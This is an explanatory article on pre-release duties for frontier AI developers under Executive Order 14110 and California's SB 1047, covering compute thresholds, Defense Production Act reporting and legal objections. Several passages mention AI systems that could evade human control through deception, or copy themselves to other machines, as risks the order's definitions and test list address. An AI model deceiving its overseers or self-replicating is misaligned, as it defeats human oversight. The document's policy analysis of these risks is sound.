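# Training-stage duties for AI models under Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047

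## What it means to regulate a model before release

Two American measures from 2023 and 2024 proposed or imposed duties on AI developers while a model was still in training, whether or not the company ever released it. Executive Order 14110 included a reporting requirement and lasted just under fifteen months. California's SB 1047 passed the legislature but never became law.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The term means a large general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public safety. The reports had to cover both current and planned training. The order's legal basis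 was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government gather information from industry. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have gone beyond reporting by requiring developers to have security measures, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety plan before training began. It would also have barred them from using a model, even internally, if doing so carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill would have applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million.

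- October 30, 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department has 90 days, until late January 2024, to impose the reporting requirement.
- During 2024: the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which collected the reports, surveys developers and proposes a rule for quarterly reporting.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: the California Assembly and then the Senate pass SB 1047.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes the bill.
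- January 2025: President Trump revokes the order.

### The stages of a model's life

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. Training adjusts these numbers by running computations on data. It happens in stages, and a law can usefully require different things at each stage.

In the planning stage, the developer chooses the model's size, assembles the data and reserves the chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, note that a state-of-the-art training run often takes tens of thousands of processors and costs millions of dollars, so companies have good reason to budget for it carefully. At this stage a law can require the developer to give notice of its plan and to have safeguards ready before the run starts, but it cannot require test results because there is no model to test yet.

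Pre-training comes next and is normally the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of data. The weights become worth stealing as the run proceeds, so a law can require the developer to secure them during this stage. It can also require the developer to be able to stop the run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) date a model's "lifecycle" from the start of its large pre-training run and treat everything the same company later does to it as work on the same model.

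The developer then post-trains the model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on selected data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Because a developer can repeat post-training many times on one pre-trained model, lawmakers have to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have produced another covered model.

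Testing includes measuring what the model can do and "red-teaming", in which testers try to draw out dangerous or unwanted behavior. A law can require these tests or, as the executive order did, leave testing to the company and require it to hand over the results. SB 1047 would have required the developer to write down its testing procedure before training.

After that, the company may start using the model itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively within the developing organization". The system does work such as writing the company's code or analyzing its experiments, often with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. The paper describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request, and internal systems that can alter experimental code or launch new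 training runs.

As a last step, the company may release the model by selling access to it, building it into a product or publishing the weights for anyone to download.

### Why a duty tied to release misses models kept inside

Suppose a statute requires a company to assess a model's risks before placing it on the market. A company that trains a model and gives it only to its own engineers never places it on the market, so it can skip the assessment without breaking the rule, even if the model is the most capable one in existence.

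The Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, comes close to regulating only release. Kwon and Casper read its enforcement provisions as applying only when a company releases a system externally, whatever the system can do.

European law is less clear-cut. The EU's AI Act defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who develops it and places it on the market, and its definition of such a model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before that step. Some duties still begin early. The European Commission expects companies to give notice while they are still planning to train a sufficiently large model, but it addresses this to companies that train "with a view to placing the model on the market". The duty can therefore apply before training starts and still depend on whether the company intends to place the model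 on the market. Kwon and Casper point to another way the Act could apply, through its rules on AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use.

What a rule covers can depend on the meaning of "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal deployment, found that in most of the cases it examined the word could extend beyond public or commercial release. The report also predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. If that is right, a rule that applies only at release will usually take effect after a frontier model is already in use.

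Release also gives regulators information about a model, because customers complain, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors take it apart. None of this happens while a model is in internal use, so a regulator learns of the model only if the company volunteers the information or the law requires disclosure. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

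### How operations are counted

Training compute is the total number of operations in a training run. It is easy to confuse with the speed of the machines, which is measured in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^26 in a week would take about 530,000 chips.

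Both measures also set a speed threshold for computing clusters, which covered networked machines able to perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

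The factor of six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, which takes two operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about twice as many operations, or four. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, counts operations this way, as does *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025).

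Training a model with a trillion active parameters (10^12) on 16.7 trillion tokens (1.67 × 10^13) takes 6 × 10^12 operations per token, or 1.002 × 10^26 in total. This is just above the 10^26-operation threshold in both measures. A model with twice the parameters and half the tokens would require the same total.

Active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, training it on the same data would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

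The formula is an approximation, and its error can decide the legal outcome for a training run near the threshold. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) compared it with a component-by-component count for Meta's Llama 2 models. The fuller count was 12% higher for the smallest model and 20% higher for the largest. If the fuller count is 20% higher, a run that the formula puts at 8.5 × 10^25 operations has crossed 10^26. The definitions in the order and the bill give a number of operations but no method of counting them. The European Commission, by contrast, supplies formulas for its own threshold of 10^25 and accepts estimates within 30%.

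The Commission's other formula estimates training compute from hardware use. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed, and the share of that speed actually achieved. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 370,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time to train. If each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it, the total is 6.5 × 10^23 operations. On the same assumptions, 10^26 operations would take 25,000 H100s about three months.

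A compute estimate for reinforcement learning has to include more steps, because the model must generate text before training on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass that generates the text, two for another that scores it with a reference model, and the usual six for training, for a total of ten.

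Whether such work counts toward the total is a legal choice. The European Commission includes fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but excludes testing and failed experiments. Heim and Koessler preferred to count pre-training alone, partly because fine-tuning usually added only around 1% to it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese company DeepSeek later used roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

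### Why compute can serve as a trigger before training

If a duty begins before training, someone must be able to tell before training whether it applies. The size of the planned run can be used for this because the developer can calculate it from the parameters and data it has chosen and the chips it has reserved. Lawmakers care about whether a model can help build a weapon or break into a power grid, but nobody can measure that, or count the model's users, before the model exists.

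Erben and colleagues infer from limited public information that, one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, a developer can be sufficiently certain that it will cross a compute threshold. They recommend that the company give a first notice when it settles its allocation of compute, typically three to four weeks before training, and make fuller submissions once the model exists. They concede that the early notice may contain little information about risk. EU practice is similar in that a company estimates its total training compute before the large run and notifies the European Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. Otherwise, it keeps tracking its compute.

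The amount of compute used to train a model is useful to a legislator only if it helps predict how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler reason that more training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability goes with greater risk. Each of these correlations has exceptions, so they call compute a "very crude proxy" and recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination.

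A compute threshold also has two practical advantages. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design, and large runs are expensive enough to keep small firms and universities out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10^26-operation run cost about $70 million in 2024, based on what they called an optimistic rental price. At that price, a model just over the 10^26 threshold would have been covered by the order but not by SB 1047, which also required a cost above $100 million.

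*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), published the month after the order was revoked, stated that no known model had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Both measures targeted the next generation of models, which were still being planned.

### Duties to report, to prepare and to refrain

A duty to report requires a company to tell the government certain facts, such as that it plans a training run, how it protects the model's weights, or what its tests found. The executive order's requirements for model developers were reporting duties. A developer that truthfully reported weak security had met its reporting duty, because the order required a description of the security measures but set no minimum for them.

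A duty to prepare requires a company to have certain measures in place by a given time. SB 1047 would have required companies to have cybersecurity, the ability to carry out a full shutdown, and a safety and security protocol (a written plan for managing the model's risks) before training began. A law can require these measures so early because they do not depend on what the finished model can do. The duty also does not require anyone in government to approve the training run.

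A duty to refrain forbids an act. SB 1047 would have prohibited the developer from using a covered model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, and from offering it to others, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. A count of operations is not enough to determine that risk, so the bill required an assessment of the particular model's capacity for harm after training and before the first such use. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using rough measures such as compute to trigger the less burdensome and more provisional requirements, and imposing the more burdensome and final ones only when there is better evidence about the model itself.

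## Executive Order 14110: the duty to report models in training

Section 4.2 of the order contained the duty to report, which covered model developers and large computing clusters. Subsection (a) specified who had to report and what they had to report. Subsection (b) set the model and cluster sizes at which the duty applied.

In both subsections, President Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports, so companies had no duty to report until the department required it. The order gave the purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The word "availability", unusual for a safety measure, tied the duty to the Defense Production Act, which is mainly a law about supply.

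### Who had to report

The duty fell first on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" mattered because nobody can know before training whether a model will be capable enough to meet the definition. Without it, a company could have argued that a model that did not yet exist was not a dual-use foundation model. The order gave no test for "demonstrating an intent". Presumably a signed contract for chips would have counted and an executive's passing remark about a future model would not, but the Commerce Department would have had to draw the line.

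Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of companies that would have to disclose their work on future large models.

The duty to report clusters was broader, applying to any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", whether or not it trained anything. A university with a large enough cluster would have had to report it, and so would a cloud company that only rented its machines out. Each report had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. These reports could have helped the government check on developers, because a company hiding a very large training run would usually have needed a cluster that somebody had to report.

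### What the reports had to contain

A developer had to report "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing the model, including the physical and cybersecurity protections for the integrity of the training process. Protecting integrity here means preventing tampering. An intruder could change how the finished model behaves by altering the training data or code, without stealing anything.

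The developer also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the weights were protected. The owner and possessor can differ, for example when a developer keeps its weights in another company's data center. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

Once a model existed, the developer had to hand over its results in red-team tests and describe what it had done to improve them. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. The agency had 270 days to produce it, until late July 2024, while the reporting was to start in January. For the months in between, the order listed the subjects on which a company had to report any tests it had run:

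- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, the code that takes advantage of them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself, for instance by copying itself to other machines

Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of tests they ran themselves. The order did not require a test for self-replication, so a developer that had never run one had nothing to report on that subject. Critics sometimes overstated this duty. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) that developers had to submit to red-teaming run by the government, which Section 4.2 did not require.

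These duties applied whether or not the company planned to release the model. A company planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations for a model that only its own engineers would use would still have had to report the plan, the run and its security, the custody of the weights and the test results. But subsection (a) did not require the company to report what the engineers then used the model for. The company could have reported truthfully without disclosing to the department that the model was writing most of the company's code, unless that work counted as part of developing another model.

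### The definition of a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) set five conditions. The model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning by predicting parts of the data instead of relying on labels that people attach), have at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

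The order gave three examples of such risks. The model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

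Unlike the other two clauses, the clause on human control describes a danger that does not need a malicious user. The word "permitting" leaves it unclear whether the model itself evades control or a person does so with the model's help. On either reading, the clause was about capability, so a developer could not have escaped it by showing that its model normally behaved honestly. The interim list of tests did not mention deception, and the closest item on it was self-replication. For the first months, then, a model could fall within the definition because it was good at deceiving its overseers, but the order did not specifically call for tests of that ability.

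A model could meet the definition regardless of its safeguards. One that could explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous still counted after the company had trained it to refuse. The phrase about easy modification has a similar effect, since further fine-tuning can remove refusals. Disregarding safeguards was sensible in a rule on models in training, because developers usually add them late and thieves who take the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

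Subsection (b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define and regularly update the "technical conditions" that would make models and computing clusters subject to reporting, so that the duty could apply before training. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary defined those conditions, numerical thresholds in the order applied.

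### The interim thresholds

The order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins. Using the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, a biological model with 10 billion parameters would cross the lower threshold after training on about 1.67 trillion tokens.

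That model shows that the two parts of the order do not fit together neatly. It probably would not meet the definition in section 3(k), because ten billion parameters arguably falls short of "tens of billions" and a model trained only on DNA has hardly been trained on broad data. Subsection (b), however, directed the Secretary to require reports for "any model" above the threshold. The more natural reading is that the interim numbers temporarily replaced the definition, since the lower threshold would otherwise have covered almost nothing. Under that reading, no one had to argue about a model's capability before it could be tested.

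The second problem with the interim wording was that it left unclear whether the duty began before training, as intended. Subsection (a) covered "planned" activities, but subsection (b) applied the duty to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a strict reading, no model meets that description until its training run has passed the threshold, so a company could have argued that it did not have to report its plans.

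The rest of the section gave the argument some support. A later passage, on foreign customers of cloud companies, described a model that "requires" more than 10^26 operations, which fits a planned run, so the drafters of section 4.2 evidently could write a forward-looking threshold. But the strict reading would have left subsection (a)'s references to planned activities and to companies intending to develop a model with no effect. It makes better sense to read the number in (b) as setting how large a model had to be, and (a) as setting when the company had to report it. The Commerce Department took this view when it later proposed a rule that expressly covered planned runs.

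The threshold for a computing cluster had three parts. The machines had to stand together in a single data center, they had to have network connections of over 100 gigabits per second, and they had to have a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The theoretical maximum is the speed the chips could reach if none of them ever waited for data. Real training runs fall well short of it. If a cluster at the threshold achieves 40% of its maximum, an assumption chosen here for illustration, it needs about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations:

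10^20 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

At the Nvidia H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the figure in the European Commission's example, such a cluster would contain about 101,000 of these chips. The cluster threshold therefore covered machines that could produce a reportable model in roughly a month, but slower machines could also produce one. A cluster a quarter of the size would need about 116 days at the same utilization, which is long but feasible. Its owner would have had no duty to report the cluster, though the developer would still have had to report the model.

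The requirement that a cluster be in a single data center left a similar gap. Two sites that each fell below 10^20 operations per second would not have counted as a large cluster, even if a developer used them together for one run. Here too, the separate duty to report the model would have covered the run, which is a good reason to have had both duties.

### What the duty left companies free to do

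A company that reported a planned training run did not have to wait for permission to start it. Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department no authority to approve or reject a run, set a minimum level of security, or order a halt if the test results were alarming. It also did not require anyone to publish anything, so outside researchers and the public would not have learned from it what the companies were building.

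Federal officials who read a worrying report would have needed some other legal power to act on it. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), surveyed the options. The most forceful was in another part of the Defense Production Act, Title I, which lets the President give some contracts priority and allocate materials and services. The government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to developers that met its conditions, or order other developers to put different work first. But LawAI called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thought it unlikely, noting that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

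The reporting duty was therefore useful mainly as a warning. Officials could have learned from the reports that a very large run was coming, who was conducting it and what the company had found, while they could still prepare or try to persuade the company. The duty depended on the company knowing what its model could do and reporting it truthfully.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

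Unlike subsection (a), subsections (c) and (d) placed duties on the companies that rent out computing power. They rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. Biden invoked an existing emergency over malicious cyber activity, first declared in 2015. He told the Secretary of Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model that could assist such activity. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Until the Secretary set other criteria, a model qualified if it both required more than 10^26 operations and trained on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have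 to pass on the same information. They would also have to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records that included names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The order called only for proposed regulations, which would not be binding until the department made them final.

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

The order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section. LawAI inferred that it relied on section 705, because the order's phrase "information, reports, or records" closely follows that section's language. The Commerce Department later confirmed this. A 2012 executive order had delegated the President's section 705 power to the department, which passed it on to its Bureau of Industry and Security.

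Section 705 (50 U.S.C. § 4555) lets the President obtain information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena or otherwise. He may require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the Act. In 2003 Congress amended the section to specify that this power includes gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

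The section also requires the President to issue regulations ensuring that officials define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before using the power, and that they use it only when no federal agency already has adequate data. If someone refuses a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court for an order, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. A neighboring section lets the government seek an injunction against violations of the Act.

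A person who willfully fails to provide required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine was small for a frontier developer, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a threshold-sized run cost about $70 million. Prison for an individual and a court order against the company were the more serious sanctions.

Companies that reported could ask for confidential treatment. The government could not then publish or disclose the information unless the President determined that withholding it was contrary to the interest of national defense, and an official who willfully broke this rule faced the same penalties as a company that refused to report. At the House hearing, the subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, doubted that this was enough. She pointed out that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email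 the year before, and she cited a warning from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could become a "target list" for foreign adversaries. Her worry was reasonable, because Section 705 punishes officials who leak but does not stop intruders, and the reports would have put the locations of the largest clusters and descriptions of how companies guarded their weights in one place.

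The bureau had mostly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments", surveys of industries that matter to defense. It completed one in 2022 on the supply chains for information and communications technology, and the Commerce Department had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994. The executive order required a related but more demanding kind of reporting, and the government had to explain why the statute allowed it.

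### The government's argument

The bureau explained its reasoning in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), ten months after the order. It began with the defense industry, where makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to make their equipment more maneuverable and accurate. Makers of signals-intelligence devices used them to filter out noise, and cybersecurity companies used them to detect attacks faster. Dual-use foundation models could improve all of these products, and other countries were working to build them into their own defenses. American defense suppliers would therefore need access to these models.

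The bureau concluded from this that the government needed each kind of information. The government needed to know how many companies were building these models, or had the hardware to build them, to decide whether to stimulate development. It needed to know how the companies tested their models because an unpredictable model is of little use in equipment whose failure could kill someone. It needed to know about cybersecurity because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model that the military relied on. It needed to know about dangerous capabilities because adversaries might use the models to develop weapons, and the government might have to invest in countermeasures or ensure that there were safeguards against theft and misuse.

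The argument is strongest on the first three points, because a government that plans to rely on a product has an ordinary interest in who makes it, whether it works and whether an enemy can sabotage it. Dangerous capabilities are further from what the Act usually covers. Whether a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon has little bearing on whether a missile manufacturer can safely use it. The government could fairly answer that the Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but that answer defends the reports as part of a broader security program rather than as a survey of suppliers.

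### Objections to the use of the Act

Opposition began before the first deadlines. According to a Politico report carried in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were working against the reporting requirement in particular. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* called the requirement an overreach that violated developers' privacy and property rights. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states objected in a filing that the order sought to regulate a technology, while the Defense Production Act was meant to encourage production.

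Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, made this objection most clearly at the March hearing. He argued that the Act exists to deal with threats to the supply of goods and services for defense, and that there was no such threat because the United States led the world in AI. Even if there had been one, he said, making developers fill in reports would not have produced any more AI.

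This argument describes the Act's history largely correctly, but it is a weak reading of section 705. The section does not require a shortage before the government may ask questions. If it did, the sentence on industry studies would make little sense, since one purpose of a study is to find out whether a shortage is coming. Nor does each request have to increase output. LawAI argued that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding, and pointed to a 2018 assessment of the supply chain for the Air Force's C-17 aircraft. The bureau used section 705 for that assessment and devoted more than ten pages of it to suppliers' spending on physical security and cybersecurity. The assessment is a close precedent for asking how a developer protects its weights, but less so for asking about biological weapons.

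Section 705 does not require an emergency, as LawAI noted, so critics' objection that there was none was weak. The Hill's opinion article *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent* made the objection in its title, and Mace observed at the hearing that the country was not at war. But another part of the Act, on keeping critical components and technology available, refers to defense requirements "during peacetime". Biden did invoke a declared emergency for the rules on foreign cloud customers, which relied on an emergency statute, but he did not need to do so for the reports from developers.

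Mehra (2025) made the most developed case against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. She accepted that the wording of section 705 would give the President significant discretion. But he may use that discretion only to enforce or administer the Act, and she argued that the order lacked a concrete "nexus" with the Act's purposes. She took this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order that President Clinton had issued under a procurement statute. The court required a clear connection between the order and the statute's purposes, however broad the statute's wording.

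To see whether Biden's order had that connection, Mehra compared it with earlier uses of the Act. Presidents had used it to expand mining during the Korean War, speed up construction of the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, and obtain ventilators and masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each case involved a tangible good and a present or foreseeable need for it. By contrast, she thought Biden's order addressed vague harms from a technology that was not in short supply, and seemed designed to inform future regulation. She thought President Trump had also exceeded the Act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open.

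Part of this case relies on the wrong passages. To show that the order's aims had little to do with defense, Mehra quoted its language about labeling AI-generated content, discrimination and the displacement of workers. That language comes from the order's opening sections on purpose and principles, which cover subjects ranging from civil rights to federal hiring. The reporting duty in section 4.2 covered training, weights, security and a short list of dangerous capabilities, and none of the subjects Mehra quoted. The section's opening sentence also referred to national defense.

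Mehra's proposed alternative also weakens her objection. She wrote that courts would probably defer to a President who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. She also counted requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI as a lawful use of the Act, though this would burden companies more than reporting the results of tests they had chosen to run. If such an order would be lawful, much of her objection is to how Biden justified section 4.2, and a better-worded order could have addressed it.

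Her argument is stronger on why the government wanted the information. The order gave a defense-related purpose in a single sentence, and the full explanation in terms of suppliers and weapons came only with the proposed rule. A skeptical judge could have suspected that the administration first wanted to monitor dangerous AI and then looked for a statute that would allow it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's description would not have dispelled that suspicion. In January 2024 she said that companies would have to share their safety data every time they trained a new large language model "so we can review it", which sounds more like supervision than a study of industrial capacity.

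Mehra further suggested that a court might apply the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA*. Under it, courts hesitate to find that Congress delegated a power of great economic and political significance unless the statute does so clearly. She conceded that courts had traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and that specific cost figures were not readily available. The bureau's own estimates suggest the burden would be small. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, and estimated that they would spend 5,000 hours a year in total on paperwork, roughly the working time of two or three people. An agency has an interest in keeping such estimates low, but the true cost would have to be many times higher before a reporting duty resembled the nationwide policies to which courts usually apply the doctrine.

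Several speakers at the hearing debated the separation of powers. Huddleston and Chilson both noted that Congress was actively considering AI bills, and Chilson argued that the Act did not let the President act first. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress was passing hardly any laws and that the President had an obligation to act on an urgent subject. Nicol Turner Lee of Brookings likewise said that the order had filled a gap that Congress could close by legislating. Connolly's and Turner Lee's arguments may be good political defenses of the order, but they do not help with the legal question, because a President's power under a statute does not grow when Congress fails to pass another one.

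The hardest objection to answer is that the order required reports "on an ongoing basis", with no end date. LawAI, which otherwise found the public arguments against the order "legally dubious", conceded that this was unusual, since earlier surveys had covered an industry at a single moment. The memo also cited President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data from companies in peacetime would intrude inappropriately into the lives of the Americans who owned and worked in them. Mace similarly said that AI was not going away, so the new powers had no logical sunset.

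Bush's remark carries less weight than it seems to, because Congress expressly approved industry studies eleven years later. The power to require reports "by regulation" and to make people keep records also fits a continuing duty. But the word "study" suggests an inquiry with a subject and an end, as does the requirement to define the scope and purpose in advance. If the department had sent developers a single survey, it would have been following established practice. A permanent reporting system for one industry was a new use of the existing language, and a court could have upheld it or struck it down.

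All of these objections share a worry about precedent. Mace asked the witnesses whether the same reasoning would let a future government demand sensitive plans from companies in any emerging field, and Chilson answered that the order offered no limiting principle. Defenders of the order could offer little reassurance, since their legal case depended on how broadly Congress had defined national defense. Later events gave some support to the worry, though not in the way the critics had expected. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against the AI developer Anthropic, which was refusing to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein (2026) judged that Biden's order had made it harder for the company to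 argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also stressed how different the two uses were. Hegseth was probably threatening to compel the company under Title I, while Biden's reporting requirement was, in Rozenshtein's words, "far more modest".

The courts appear never to have ruled on section 4.2. Nobody had challenged it in court by the time of LawAI's July 2024 memo. In January 2025, Mehra still described judicial review as a possibility, and President Trump revoked the order that month.

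## The Commerce Department's 2024 survey and proposed quarterly reports

The Commerce Department imposed the reporting duty once, in January 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey. In September the bureau proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. Developers therefore appear to have reported under section 4.2 only in response to the survey.

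### The January survey

The bureau issued the survey on January 26, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. According to the proposed rule in the Federal Register, it went to companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. The notice does not explain who identified them or how. Commerce Secretary Raimondo told Reuters that companies would have 30 days to respond, which would make the answers due around February 25, and that she would treat a refusal as "a red flag". Shepardson (2024) reported her remarks on January 29 and wrote that the department had yet to send the survey. The bureau's own date is more likely to be right, and it fits the White House's January 29 fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), which described the duty as already in force.

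Nobody in government named the survey's recipients or said how many there were. An article carried by the Stanford Emerging Technology Review mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies whose projects officials would now learn about, but that was only the journalist's expectation.

The best evidence of what the survey asked is a comment on the September rule from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies. SIIA (2024) asked the bureau to refine the benchmarks it collected on models' general performance and its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. SIIA also wanted less emphasis on a "pause" in development or deployment, and a more modest description of what outside evaluators do, since they rarely decide whether a model is fit for release. The bureau therefore seems to have already been asking companies for more than a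 list of training runs, including when they would stop work on a model and who outside the company had a say.

The bureau does not appear to have disclosed how many companies replied, whether any refused, what they reported or what officials did with the answers. Its September press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the exercise a "pilot survey" and gave no results. The proposed rule, published two days later, gave none either. Although the bureau had surveyed the developers themselves eight months earlier, it cited a public database kept by the research organization Epoch AI to support its statement that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

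Confidentiality under section 705 explains why the bureau kept individual answers secret, but it does not fully explain why the bureau published no summary. The bureau's assessment of the C-17 supply chain, for example, reported on suppliers' security spending as a group. The bureau may have withheld a summary this time because the pool included perhaps a handful of AI developers, so even an average might have revealed a company's answers. The bureau was more open about its other work that month. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Deploys Assessment On The Use Of Mature-node Chip* (2024) announced a survey on older types of chips on January 18 and explained its purpose.

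On the day the survey went out, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government documents. The foundation wanted to know why the administration had invoked emergency powers over AI, according to Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). It had filed its request in November, before developers had given any answers it could request.

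### What would have triggered a report

The proposed rule would have required companies to come forward on their own, whereas a survey reaches only the companies that officials already know about. It would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which included American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law, their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. Universities and nonprofit laboratories would also have been covered.

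Such a person had to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or if it was acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above the size threshold. It also had to notify the bureau if it planned to begin either activity within six months.

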